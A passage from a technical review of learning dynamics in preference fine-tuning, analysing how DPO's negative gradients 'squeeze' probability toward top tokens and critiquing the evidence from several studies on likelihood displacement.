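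| SLiC | 1 | 1 | Once the log-probabilities differ by $\delta$ |
| SPPO | $\kappa - 2r^+$ | $\kappa + 2r^-$ | At $r^- = -\kappa/2$, then it reverses |

Ren and Sutherland instead describe SPPO as two upward pushes, a larger one on the chosen response and a smaller one on the rejected response. They argue that it is more stable partly because it removes the large negative gradient, since neither log-probability has a minus sign in front of it in the loss. Ren's thesis repeats this reading.

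The SPPO loss doesn't support this claim. At the start of training both changes are zero, so SPPO pushes the rejected response down and the chosen one up with equal weight $\kappa$. Ren and Sutherland print the squared losses of IPO and SPPO with an extra minus sign, which must be a mistake because it would make training move away from the targets. Even the SPPO residual they print has opposite signs for the two responses at the start.

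A better explanation for SPPO's stability is that it stops pushing a rejected response down at a point that depends on that response alone. IPO and SLiC stop when the gap between the chosen and rejected responses is wide enough, and both responses can become much less likely before that happens. SPPO also samples its responses from the model, so the rejected ones are less likely to start out improbable. But as long as any of these losses is still pushing a rejected token down, it moves the logits at that position in the usual direction, $p - e_y$.

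### How a squeeze reaches other texts

To connect the squeeze on the trained response with changes elsewhere, Ren works backwards from the change in log-probabilities at $\chi_u$ to the push on the logits, and then applies that push to $\chi_o$. With the factors in the order that matrix multiplication requires (the thesis puts the inverse last), the formula is

$$\Delta(\chi_o) = A(\chi_o)\, K(\chi_o, \chi_u)\,\big[A(\chi_u)\, K(\chi_u, \chi_u)\big]^{\dagger}\, \Delta(\chi_u)$$

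Here $\Delta$ is the vector of changes in log-probability and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. The reconstruction is exact if only the last layer changes. In general it is approximate, because different pushes on the logits can produce the same change in probabilities.

Ren concludes that the damage to another response depends on how severe the squeeze was, how similar the two texts are, and how confident the model already is about the other text. The last-layer case makes this more precise. Let $p^u$ be the distribution at the trained position, $p^o$ the one at the observed position, and $c$ the similarity of their features relative to the trained position's similarity with itself. A small downward push on token $y$ then changes any other token $i$ at the observed position by

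$$\Delta \log p_i^o \approx \varepsilon c\,\Big(p_i^u + p_y^o - \sum_j p_j^u\, p_j^o\Big)$$

If the two positions are the same, this is the rule from the single-position case. Otherwise, the sum is the chance that one draw from each distribution gives the same token.

For example, let E again be the target in the five-token distribution, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, but let the observed position favour B instead of A.

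| Token | Trained position, before | Observed position, before | Observed position, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.120 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.600 | 0.602 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.233 |
| D | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.044 |
| E | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

A, the favourite at the trained position, gains the most, although it ranks only third at the observed one. B hardly changes. So a squeeze in one context does not necessarily strengthen the top token in another. It does so most clearly when both contexts favour the same token, in which case nearly all the others lose. Tokens that rank first in many contexts should therefore gain from many separate pushes. If $c$ is negative, all of these changes reverse. In a full network, $K$ can also mix tokens, so that a push on one token's logit moves the logits of others.

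### Positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite

Squeezing persists in DPO even if paired pushes cancel wherever the two responses share a context. Ren argues that this is because upward pushes spread probability out as they accumulate over a dataset, while downward pushes concentrate it. The difference matters because a prompt such as "My favorite video game is" has many good continuations.

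The five-token distribution shows both patterns. If C, D and E each get one upward push of size 0.5, all computed from the same starting point, A falls from 0.60 to 0.38, while C rises to 0.22 and D to 0.12. If the pushes are downward instead, A rises to 0.76, and B drops from 0.25 to 0.19 even though it wasn't a target.

But these two updates move the logits by exactly opposite amounts, so doing both at once would change nothing. Negative gradients can outweigh positive ones in paired training only if the two pushes are unequal, and the residuals can make them so. If the top token has a probability of 0.9 and one other token has the rest, an upward push on the top token has a length of only 0.14 per unit of step size, because the model already predicts it. A downward push on a token with almost no probability has a length of 1.35. After SFT on the chosen responses, many of their tokens are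 already likely, so their upward pushes are short from the start.

Ren applies the idea to a single chosen response in a dataset of $N$ pairs. Training on that response pushes its probability up, and this effect is strong but local. Training on the rejected response in the same pair pulls it down somewhat, because the two share a prompt. The other $N-1$ rejected responses each have a tiny effect, but together they can outweigh the upward push. The downward pressure also grows as training makes the rejected responses less likely.

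In this argument Ren ignores the upward pushes from the other $N-1$ chosen responses, reasoning that these are too dissimilar to matter in a diverse dataset. But the downward pushes act through the same kernel, and the rejected responses are presumably about as dissimilar. The argument works only if the upward pushes are shorter, point in less consistent directions, or come from contexts with different predictions. The difference in residual length is a plausible reason, but Ren does not measure it.

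Ren's test uses a small two-gram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. The vocabulary has 16 tokens. Each preceding token has a fixed random feature vector, and training changes only the last layer. Ren draws positive and negative sequences of equal length, choosing every token uniformly at random. Training on only the positive sequences flattens the predicted distributions. Training on both kinds with equal learning rates makes the distributions noticeably more peaked, and the top token sometimes changes during training. Ren takes this as confirmation that pushing one sequence up and another down does not cancel out, and that squeezing accumulates.

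The experiment shows that paired training can produce peaks, but the peaks may not come from squeezing. The positive and negative tokens have the same random distribution, so to first order their effects on the logits cancel on average. But by chance, some tokens follow a given context more often in the positive sequences than in the negative ones. Training raises the logits of these tokens and lowers others, and softmax turns the differences into peaks.

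This would happen even if every positive and negative push shared a context, in which case squeezing cancels exactly. Starting from a flat distribution over 16 tokens, 128 such pairs with a step of 0.5 would spread the logits with a standard deviation of about 2. The token that gained the most by chance would typically end up with close to half the probability. Running the experiment with shared contexts would show how much of the effect is due to chance and how much to squeezing.

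### Does similarity stay stable during training?

The decomposition for a single step holds however the kernel changes later, but adding up many steps requires an assumption about those changes. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable, so an example that strongly affects a second text and barely affects a third will continue to do so. Neural tangent kernel theory usually makes the stronger assumption that $K$ itself hardly changes. That holds for very wide, suitably initialized networks at very small learning rates, but may well fail in language model fine-tuning.

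The researchers used the digits to check directly how the kernel changes during training. At each epoch, they computed the kernel for every pair among 200 images, 20 of each digit. They reduced each kernel to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and averaged the norms by digit. The results were messy for roughly the first 30 of 1,000 epochs. After that, the norms still changed a lot, but their ranking remained fairly stable, with 4 and 9 close together and 6 and 7 far apart. The kernel changed much less late in training, the stage that most resembles fine-tuning, than at the start.

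This supports the assumption for the strength of an influence, but it is weaker evidence for the direction, because a kernel that changed sign would have the same norm.

For language models the full calculation is too expensive. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the kernel for a single pair of token positions has 2.5 billion entries, and each is an inner product over all the model's parameters. Ren and Sutherland use a lower bound instead. A product of matrices cannot have a larger norm than the product of their norms, so, ignoring the error term,

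$$\frac{\lVert \Delta \log \pi \rVert_F^2}{\lVert A \rVert_F^2\, \lVert G \rVert_F^2} \;\le\; \eta^2\, \lVert K \rVert_F^2$$

Everything on the left can be computed from the model's predictions. They tracked this quantity during SFT on several types of response and during DPO. They also tracked the average change in log-probability over all tokens and positions, whose sign shows whether the influence was mostly upward or downward. Both measures stayed relatively stable.

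A stable lower bound is much weaker evidence than the digit experiment, because the bound can stay level while the kernel grows. It can also be far below the true value if the residual points in a direction that the kernel barely transmits. The bound is also calculated from the changes in log-probability that the framework is supposed to explain, so its stability partly reflects the smoothness of the training curves. A more direct check would be to compute the kernel for a sample of token pairs in a small language model, which is feasible because a single entry requires only the gradients of two logits.

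## Why does off-policy preference data make squeezing worse?

A response written by a person or another model will usually contain some tokens that the trained model would rarely choose. Pushing these tokens down causes the worst squeezing, because nearly all of the probability that the top token gains then comes from tokens that training wasn't trying to push down.

How unlikely such text is depends on how the writer's habits compare with the model's. Write $p$ for the model's distribution at some position and $q$ for the writer's. The average log-probability that the model gives to the writer's token is

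$$\sum_i q_i \log p_i = -H(q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy of the writer's distribution $q$, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much $q$ differs from the model's distribution $p$. For the model's own samples, $q$ equals $p$, so the divergence is zero and the average log-probability is $-H(p)$. Someone else's text tends to have a lower average because the writer varies the wording more than the model does, or prefers different words.

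In the earlier five-token distribution, the model gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.25, C 0.10, D 0.049 and E 0.001. If a writer chose these tokens with probabilities 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, the writer's tokens would have an average log-probability of −2.28 under the model, compared with −1.04 for the model's own samples. Over 100 similar positions, the expected totals would be −228 and −104. Outside text can also score higher than the model's own samples. A writer who always chose A would average −0.51 per token. Ren and Sutherland do not measure how unlikely off-policy responses are.

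The two distributions also determine the average effect of pushing down the writer's tokens. A push against token $y$ changes the logits by $\varepsilon(p - e_y)$, so averaging over the writer's choices gives

$$\overline{\Delta z} = \varepsilon\,(p - q)$$

On average, a token's logit rises if the model uses it more often than the writer does, and falls if the model uses it less often. With $\varepsilon = 1$ in the example, A's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.70. B's falls from 0.25 to 0.20, although the writer and the model use B equally often. If the writer used every token as often as the model does, the average logit change would be zero. With a fixed dataset, the model's distribution $p$ moves away from the writer's distribution $q$ during training, so the average change grows. This describes only the downward half of a DPO update, and the upward half offsets it where the chosen and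 rejected responses share a context.

### DPO's weight does not depend on how likely a response is

The weight $\beta(1-a)$ is the only part of the DPO loss that slows the downward push. At the first step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so $a = 1/2$ and every pair in the dataset gets the same weight, $\beta/2$.

In this example, two preference pairs have the same prompt and chosen response, and their rejected responses differ only in the last token. At that position, the model gives token A a probability of 0.70, B 0.20, C 0.0998 and D 0.0002. One rejected response ends in B and has a total log-probability of −100. The other ends in D, which makes it a thousand times less likely, at −106.9. The table shows what the push on the last token does in each case, with changes per unit of step size for a small step.

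| | Rejected response ends in B | Rejected response ends in D |
|---|---|---|
| DPO weight at the first step, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Change in C's log-probability | −0.24 | −0.44 |
| Share of A's gain that comes from the target | 90% | 0.3% |

The weights are equal, but C loses log-probability nearly twice as fast when the target is D. Almost all of A's gain comes from B and C.

The thousandfold difference doesn't affect the weight later in training either, because the weight depends only on how much each response's log-probability has changed from the reference model's. If both rejected responses lose 20 units of log-probability and the chosen one loses 5, both pairs have a gap of 15 and a weight of about 0.018.

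In practice, the weight may not fall very far. Mouiche and Bahi calculated the average weight on held-out pairs for four models and two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH (human judgments of chatbot replies) and UltraFeedback (AI ratings of responses). Over the first 4,500 training examples of ordinary DPO, this average fell by between 3.7% and 67.6%, so about a third or more of it remained in every case. The weight on the training pairs themselves may have fallen faster.

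Adam can further weaken this slowing effect because it divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. If the weights of all pairs shrink slowly and together, the estimate shrinks too, and the step stays about as large as before.

Off-policy data does not always cause visible damage. On Anthropic-HH, Mouiche and Bahi found that the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.9 with Pythia-410M, a small open model, but by only 0.06 with LLaMA-7B. However, LLaMA-7B's log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses widened by only 0.8, so it had hardly learned the preferences. A longer run or a higher learning rate might have changed the result.

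### Longer SFT before DPO

The same rejected response can do more or less damage depending on how peaked the model's distribution is when DPO starts. Ren and Sutherland tested this on Anthropic-HH by running SFT for 0, 1 or 10 epochs (passes through the training data) before DPO. In the runs with SFT, the probabilities of most tracked responses fell much faster once DPO started than they had during SFT, and the fall was steeper after ten epochs of SFT than after one. Both stages used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, so a change in learning rate can't explain the faster fall during DPO.

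The results are reported as curves, without rates. Judging by the axes of the plots, the log-probability of unrelated English text was about −280 before SFT, −260 after one epoch and −350 after ten, so one epoch may have made little difference.

Ren and Sutherland give two reasons for the steeper fall. Longer SFT makes the model's predictions more peaked, and it eventually pushes the rejected response further down. Peakedness appears to matter far more under the first-order rule, which changes a bystander's log-probability by $\varepsilon(p_i + p_y - S)$, where $S$ is the sum of the squared probabilities and rises as predictions become more peaked. Once the target's probability $p_y$ is 0.001, making it a hundred times smaller alters that change by less than $0.001\varepsilon$. Raising $S$ from 0.5 to 0.9 nearly doubles the drop in an unlikely bystander's log-probability.

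Some direct evidence suggests that SFT raises $S$. In Ren and Sutherland's plots, a measure of peakedness that increases with $S$ rose during SFT, fastest on the chosen responses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* reports that a vision-language model's predictive entropy dropped steeply during ordinary SFT on image captions. The rejected responses, by contrast, became slightly more likely early in SFT and lost probability only later.

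This experiment shows that the model's state matters, but it does not compare off-policy with on-policy data, because the preference pairs never changed. Longer SFT also raises the probability of the chosen responses, which gives them further to fall. That can explain at most part of the faster decline, because the probability of scrambled text also fell faster, even though SFT had been lowering it from the start.

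### Which tokens carry the effect?

Even an off-policy response contains some likely tokens, because much of an English sentence is predictable from what comes before, whoever wrote it. The total log-probability doesn't show which tokens are unlikely. Ten tokens with probability 0.12 each have about the same total as eight with probability 0.6 each and two with probability 0.0002 each.

Predictable tokens contribute very little to the push, because the residual is short wherever the model already expects the token.

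But an unlikely token doesn't always do much harm. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 100 possible words, $S$ is about 0.01, and the log-probability of even the least likely bystander falls by only about $0.01\varepsilon$. If the model is almost certain of one word and the writer uses another, $S$ is close to 1 and the drop is close to $\varepsilon$. Most of the damage should therefore come from positions where the model confidently predicts a different word from the one the writer used.

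Ren and Sutherland leave token-level dynamics to future work. Mouiche and Bahi get closer to measuring them, because their gate depends on the token probabilities in each rejected response. One version uses the geometric mean of these probabilities, and the other uses their tenth percentile, the probability that separates the least likely tenth of the tokens from the rest.

For Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, the median value of the first gate was 0.7 to 0.8 early in training, corresponding to a geometric mean of roughly 0.12. The second gate was active on about 47% of examples. If "active" means that the statistic was below its threshold, about a tenth or more of the tokens in the rejected responses of those examples had a probability under 0.005.

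These figures describe $p_y$ but not $S$, so they do not show how often an unlikely token coincided with a confident prediction. Each gate also scales the push on the whole response, not on single tokens. Chosen responses gained 1.30 log units with the percentile gate and 1.17 with the geometric-mean gate. Mouiche and Bahi suggest that the percentile locates the harmful tokens more precisely, but the difference is small and the gates also differ in strength. The geometric-mean gate can reduce the push to 0.7% of its normal size, while the percentile gate never reduces it below 44%. Scaling the push on each token separately, according to both $p_y$ and $S$, would be a better test.

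### Easy negatives

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* traces the problem to easy negatives. According to its analysis, DPO's weight vanishes for extremely easy negatives but not for moderately easy ones, with log-probabilities of about −5 to −10. The analysis treats a low probability as a drop from the reference model's probability. If a rejected caption has a log-probability of −10 under both the trained and reference models, its probability hasn't dropped. If the chosen caption's probability hasn't changed either, the pair gets the full weight of $\beta/2$.

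The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. At $\beta = 0.1$, which is within the range the paper considers, its lowest value of $a$ for these captions, 0.8, requires the chosen caption's log-probability to have risen by about 14 relative to the rejected caption's. A rejected caption now at −10 cannot have fallen by more than 10, because log-probabilities never exceed zero, so the chosen caption's log-probability would have to have risen by at least about 4. The paper's concern about leftover gradients is valid, but the problem starts at the first step, before DPO has separated any pair.

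One of the paper's experiments is hard to reconcile with the off-policy explanation. It compares DPO using rejected captions written by GPT-4 with DPO using rejected captions from the model's own beam search, which looks for high-probability outputs. Before DPO, the model scored 136.8 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions. DPO raised this to 137.2 with GPT-4's captions and lowered it to 135.5 with the model's own. If unlikely rejected responses were the main problem, the model's own captions should have worked better.

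The paper attributes the drop to a higher share of easy negatives among the beam-search captions, which is odd because beam search favours likely captions. A simpler explanation is that some of these captions were about as good as the human ones. The researchers picked them at random from five candidates and excluded only exact matches with the human caption, so DPO may have pushed down good answers. GPT-4's captions were small alterations of the chosen ones, so the upward push on the chosen caption and the downward push on the rejected one would also have cancelled over their shared opening words. The comparison measured caption quality, not squeezing, so it is weak evidence for or against the claim that off-policy data makes squeezing worse.

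### Does the gradient vanish for off-policy pairs?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), who also work on vision-language models, argue in *P2-DPO* that strictly off-policy pairs produce almost no gradient. If they were right, the downward push would vanish along with the upward one, and such pairs would cause no squeezing.

In DPO, the implicit reward of an unlikely chosen response depends on its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. They argue that as the reference probability approaches zero, the reward grows without limit, $a$ approaches 1 and the weight vanishes.

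This holds only if the numerator stays fixed while the denominator shrinks, but the two are equal at the start of DPO. The ratio is therefore 1, the reward 0 and the weight $\beta/2$, whether the chosen response has a probability of $e^{-100}$ or $e^{-1000}$. The gradient fades only after the model has learned a good deal from the pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap between the chosen and rejected log-ratios has to reach about 46 before the weight falls to $0.01\beta$. If the rejected response's log-probability stayed the same, a chosen response that started at −100 would have to rise to −54.

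Zhang and colleagues also conclude that DPO cannot teach a response that the reference model would never produce. This limit does not apply literally, because softmax with finite logits gives every token a positive probability, but a very unlikely response may take many steps to learn.

Evidence that off-policy pairs are hard to learn from comes from a metric called implicit preference strength. It averages −58.5 on RLHF-V, a dataset in which people corrected a model's hallucinated answers, and is negative for 68% of the pairs. For two kinds of pairs that the trained model generated itself, the averages are 12.4 and 45.6.

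If the metric is the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's, as its name suggests, the model usually assigns a lower probability to the human correction than to the original answer. DPO would then be raising the probability of the less likely response. Squeezing should be weaker on such pairs than on pairs whose rejected response is the unlikely one, although both kinds count as off-policy.

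## Has squeezing been observed in real language models?

When researchers run DPO on small language models, the tokens a model ranks first gain probability, and nearly every other text the researchers score becomes less likely. Ren and Sutherland measured this most thoroughly, on models with at most 2.8 billion parameters. Other groups have since reported similar patterns, including one in a 72-billion-parameter model, but several of their experiments did not measure which tokens gained probability.

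### The probe dataset

Nobody can follow every possible response to a prompt, so Ren and Sutherland tracked a small set of texts that resemble the trained responses to different degrees. For training, they drew 5,000 preference pairs at random from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. They then picked 500 of those pairs as probes and collected 14 responses to each probe's prompt:

- the answer the model gave before any fine-tuning
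- the chosen response and three rewordings of it, one by the model itself and two by ChatGPT (one meant to keep the meaning, the other to keep the format but change the meaning)
- the rejected response and the same three kinds of rewording
- three unrelated English texts, namely the chosen response to another training prompt, the chosen response to a test prompt, and a random sentence by ChatGPT
- two scrambled texts, made by shuffling the words of the chosen response and of a random sentence

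Every 25 updates, they scored these texts with teacher forcing and averaged the log-probability of each type over the 500 prompts. They repeated the experiments with Pythia models of 410M, 1B, 1.4B and 2.8B parameters and Qwen1.5 models of 0.5B and 1.8B.

The categories are less distinct than their labels imply. In the example that Ren and Sutherland print, the rejected response offers more help if the user describes their situation. For one rewording, ChatGPT was told to change the meaning as much as possible, but the result makes the same offer in other words. Differences between the two kinds of ChatGPT rewording are therefore hard to interpret. Comparisons between rewordings, unrelated text and scrambled text are much more reliable.

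### Everything on the list fell

The gap in likelihood between the chosen and rejected responses kept growing during DPO, so training was working as measured by the loss. But both responses became less likely, and so did rewordings of each. The likelihood of the rejected response fell fastest, followed by its rewordings, then rewordings of the chosen response, and then the chosen response itself. Unrelated and scrambled texts also became less likely.

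Ren and Sutherland write that none of the tracked responses rose in probability during DPO. But their appendix includes results for Pythia-410M, 1B and 2.8B and Qwen1.5-0.5B in which the chosen response's probability rose at first and fell later. A short run could therefore end before the decline is visible.

The influence decomposition explains the order of the curves, since the push on the trained responses also acts, more weakly, on similar texts. But similarity to the rejected response doesn't easily explain why all the curves fell. If the downward push had spread only to similar texts, the curves for unrelated text should have fallen much less than the curve for the rejected response, and some should have risen.

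Mouiche and Bahi later quantified this comparison with Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, using the same kinds of probe text. The log-probability of the rejected response, which DPO was pushing down, fell by 26.35. For their group of unrelated and scrambled texts, it fell slightly more, by 27.55.

Squeezing can produce this result. Almost every word in scrambled text is unexpected, and each unexpected word loses probability to the model's top token at that position. A rejected response is ordinary English, so the model already expects many of its tokens, and these lose little probability or even gain some. Similarity could still play some part, because texts that look unrelated to a reader might have similar gradients. Neither group computed the kernel for a language model, so they cannot rule this out.

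### Measuring the most likely tokens

To find where the lost probability went, Ren and Sutherland took the model's top-ranked token at each position in the chosen response and added up the log-probabilities of those tokens. Over eight epochs of DPO, this sum rose from −113 to −63. That is a larger gain than the chosen response made during SFT, where its log-probability rose from −130 to −90, even though SFT directly increases the probability of that response.

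For a 100-token response, a rise in log-probability from −113 to −63 means that the geometric mean of the top token's probability rose from 0.32 to 0.53. This is a large increase, but 0.53 is still far from certainty.

Ren and Sutherland conclude that they have found the missing probability. That conclusion makes sense for individual tokens, but less so for whole responses. A response with a log-probability of −130 has a probability below $10^{-56}$, so all 14 probe texts together had almost no probability to lose. The measurement shows that the model's next-token predictions became more concentrated.

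The paper's main comparison sets the top tokens under DPO against the chosen response under SFT, which are different quantities. An appendix plot compares the top tokens under both methods and shows that their sum also rises during SFT, though more slowly. SFT has no negative gradient, so a rise alone is weak evidence of squeezing. The stronger evidence is that the rise is faster under DPO and comes with a fall in the likelihood of nearly all the other texts.

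The same plot includes the probability left over for all the other tokens, which would be a more direct measure of what they lost. Ren and Sutherland report that this probability changed faster in DPO than in SFT, but some of the values were too small for the computer's number format, so they extended the curve with a straight line.

### What the top-token sum leaves out

The sum adds up the log-probabilities of the model's top tokens at each position in the chosen response, so it isn't the log-probability of any response. Suppose the chosen response is "Try baking soda overnight." The model might rank "You" first at the start, "using" after "Try", "soda" after "Try baking", and a full stop after "Try baking soda". Together, these four tokens spell "You using soda.", which the model would be unlikely to write, because each token was ranked first after the words of the chosen response, not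 after the other top tokens. To learn how freely written text changes, researchers have to sample from the model.

The measure also uses the contexts of the chosen response, where DPO pushes the chosen tokens up, while the downward push acts in the contexts of the rejected response. Once the two responses diverge, the sum can reflect squeezing only to the extent that it spreads from the rejected response's contexts to those of the chosen response.

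The upward push can also raise the top-token sum by itself, because the chosen token is often the top token already. Suppose it is the top token at 60 of 100 positions, and DPO raises its probability there from 0.5 to 0.7. This adds about 20 to the top-token sum. If the chosen token drops from 0.05 to 0.01 at the other 40 positions, the chosen response's log-probability still falls by about 44 overall. The top-token sum can therefore rise partly because of ordinary learning, even when the chosen response becomes less likely. Splitting the sum by whether the chosen token ranks first would help separate ordinary learning from squeezing, but Ren and Sutherland report only the total.

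Another problem is that they pick the top token afresh at each measurement, whereas squeezing predicts a gain for the token that was most likely before the update. The sum would also rise if a different token overtook that one and then became very likely. Choosing the top tokens before DPO and tracking those same tokens throughout would test the prediction more directly.

The experiments were also small by current standards, and they reused the same 5,000 training pairs, sometimes for eight or more epochs. In one of their experiments, Luo and colleagues ran DPO for only one epoch. The 500 probes come from the training pairs, so some of the change could be specific to prompts the model saw repeatedly. Ren and Sutherland built a second probe set from test prompts, but they report results on it only for SFT.

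Ren and Sutherland's curves are averages over the probes and don't show how much individual prompts vary. Long responses have more negative log-probability sums, so they probably dominate these averages. The same average could also result from severe squeezing on a minority of prompts and very little on the rest. Ren describes the trends as quite consistent across models from 410M to 3B parameters. That supports the general pattern of the probe curves, but the plots for the additional models don't include the top-token sum.

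### Independent measurements

The later studies differ in whether they looked at the top tokens at all.

| Study | Model and data | Evidence on the top tokens under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mouiche and Bahi | Pythia-410M, Anthropic-HH | Sum rose by 5.85 |
| Mouiche and Bahi | Qwen1.5-7B and LLaMA-7B, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback | No figures, only changes in chosen and rejected responses |
| Luo and colleagues | GPT-2 on WebGPT Comparisons, Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR | Curves for the "most confident" response |
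| Luo and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Gemma-2B-IT | None, only losses, benchmark scores or refusal rates |
| *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, image captions | Top token often above 80% in selected examples |

Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia-410M run is the closest to a replication. They trained on 5,001 pairs for five epochs, at the learning rate Ren and Sutherland used for SFT followed by DPO. The chosen response's log-probability fell by 11.90, while that of the top tokens rose by 5.85. They measured the changes in chosen and rejected responses on held-out data, so the decline extends to prompts the model had not trained on.

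The top tokens gained 5.85 units, far less than Ren and Sutherland's 50. For a 100-token response, that raises the typical top-token probability by about 6%, compared with 65% for a gain of 50. The shorter run may explain some of the difference. Squeezing would still produce a small gain alongside large losses when the top token already has much of the probability.

These numbers also seem to vary a good deal between runs. In an appendix, Mouiche and Bahi report a second DPO baseline with the same model, dataset and training budget, in which the chosen response fell by only 4.84. They do not explain the difference. The chosen response fell in both runs, but the size of the effect is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

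Luo and colleagues plotted their curves for the most confident response in two further settings: GPT-2 on WebGPT Comparisons, a set of human judgments of answers to questions, and Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. They compare ordinary training with their modified optimizer and report that the modification stops the most confident response from becoming more likely, which implies that it did so under ordinary training. They give no numbers in the text and don't define how they construct this response. If they used the top-token sum, it has the same limits as Ren and Sutherland's.

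### Larger models

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* has the most direct evidence from a large model. In one experiment, the researchers ran DPO on 10,000 simple examples from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and compared the model's predictions on 1,000 fixed probes before and after training. The total variation distance between the two sets of predictions was typically about 0.45, meaning that 45% of the probability had moved from some tokens to others. The Jensen-Shannon distance, another standard measure of the difference between distributions, was about 0.30.

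Together, the two distances are consistent with squeezing, but neither shows which tokens gained probability. If the top token's probability rose from 0.35 to 0.80 and all the others shrank in proportion, the total variation would be 0.45 and the Jensen-Shannon distance about 0.33. Other shifts, including a switch to a new top token, could give similar values.

The researchers also plotted the five most likely tokens for selected examples. After ordinary DPO, the top token often had more than 80% of the probability. The examples don't show how common this concentration was across the 1,000 probes, and the text doesn't give the top token's probability before DPO.

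The model's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.12 to 0.25. Together with the more peaked predictions, this suggests that the model's confidence grew more than its accuracy.

The paper attributes the concentration to easy negatives. But it also calls the drop in entropy during its ordinary SFT run a clear sign of squeezing, even though SFT has no negative gradient. By that standard, any training that makes a model more confident would count as squeezing. The DPO result is stronger evidence because it compares the same model before and after preference training. The upward push on the chosen captions may have contributed, though, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the downward push on the rejected ones.

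Mouiche and Bahi's results for 7B models are harder to interpret because they cover only the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. The table shows the changes in log-probability on Anthropic-HH. The last column divides the drop in the chosen response's log-probability by the growth in the gap between the two responses, to adjust for how much each model had learned.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Growth of the gap | Chosen loss per unit of gap |
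|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −11.90 | −26.35 | 14.45 | 0.82 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | −6.24 | −10.45 | 4.21 | 1.48 |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.06 | −0.88 | 0.82 | 0.07 |

The larger models look less affected in terms of raw changes, but Qwen1.5-7B lost more than Pythia-410M relative to the growth of the gap. Mouiche and Bahi conclude that scale alone does not determine squeezing, which is reasonable for the chosen response. However, these results strictly measure likelihood displacement, and showing whether squeezing occurred would require scoring the top tokens.

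LLaMA-7B, whose gap had hardly grown, may have been at an earlier stage. Its chosen response had risen by 1.13 on UltraFeedback, and in Ren and Sutherland's smaller models, the chosen response also rose at first and then fell.

Luo and colleagues' other experiments provide little evidence of where probability went. For Mistral-7B, they report training and evaluation losses, accuracy on preference pairs and benchmark scores. For Gemma-2B-IT, they report how often the model refuses harmful requests. Ordinary DPO lowered that rate from 72.3% to 70.8% on test prompts. Squeezing could cause such a drop, but so could anything else that makes refusals less likely.

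## Is squeezing the reason chosen responses lose probability?

Squeezing can lower the probability of a chosen response, but it is not the only cause. Chosen responses have lost probability in an experiment where squeezing should have been absent. The most likely cause there is a change in the model's internal representations, which are held fixed in the derivation of the squeezing effect.

### Where the two responses share a context

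Where the two responses share a context, the DPO pushes cancel except for an equal rise and fall in the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens. Write $p_+$ and $p_-$ for the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens. A small step of size $\varepsilon$ then gives

$$\Delta \log p_+ \approx \varepsilon\,(1 - p_+ + p_-), \qquad \Delta \log p_i \approx -\varepsilon\,(p_+ - p_-) \quad \text{for any other token } i$$

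The first expression is never negative, so the chosen token gains probability. This holds at any step size because no other logit rises. The probabilities of all the other tokens change by the same factor, so the most likely of them is not favored over the rest and squeezing does not occur.

If training changes only the output layer, a chosen response can lose probability only after it diverges from the rejected response. From that point, lowering the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of the chosen response, because their contexts are similar.

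For example, suppose the model gives the chosen token a probability of 0.9 and gives B the other 0.1. The upward push raises the chosen token's log-probability by only $0.02\varepsilon$, because that token's probability is already high. Suppose also that at one position in the rejected response, the model gives B a probability close to 1, and training pushes down a very unlikely token. If the similarity between the two positions is 0.5, this push lowers the chosen token's log-probability by $0.05\varepsilon$ under the cross-context rule. The chosen token's log-probability therefore falls overall, so squeezing is at least a possible cause of the decline.

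### A fall within a single shared context

Razin and colleagues tested a case in which the texts never diverge. They used the Persona dataset, where the model says in one token whether it agrees with the statement in the prompt. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single randomly selected prompt. The chosen token lost probability in every run, although it would have had to gain probability if only the output layer had changed.

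The table gives more of their results besides the one for "No" over "Never" in OLMo-1B. It shows the chosen token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen, rejected | Before | Lowest | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 | 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 | 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
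| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 | 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

In every row, the chosen token's starting probability averaged more than one half. It was the top token, so under the squeezing account, even pushing down the rejected token alone should have raised the chosen token's probability.

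The experiment also shows that the decline can happen without several training examples or long responses, which earlier papers had proposed as causes. Similar declines occurred in models that had skipped SFT, and with the IPO loss instead of DPO. But training repeatedly on one prompt is artificial, so the result doesn't show how much of the decline in ordinary DPO has the same cause.

### When the hidden vector moves

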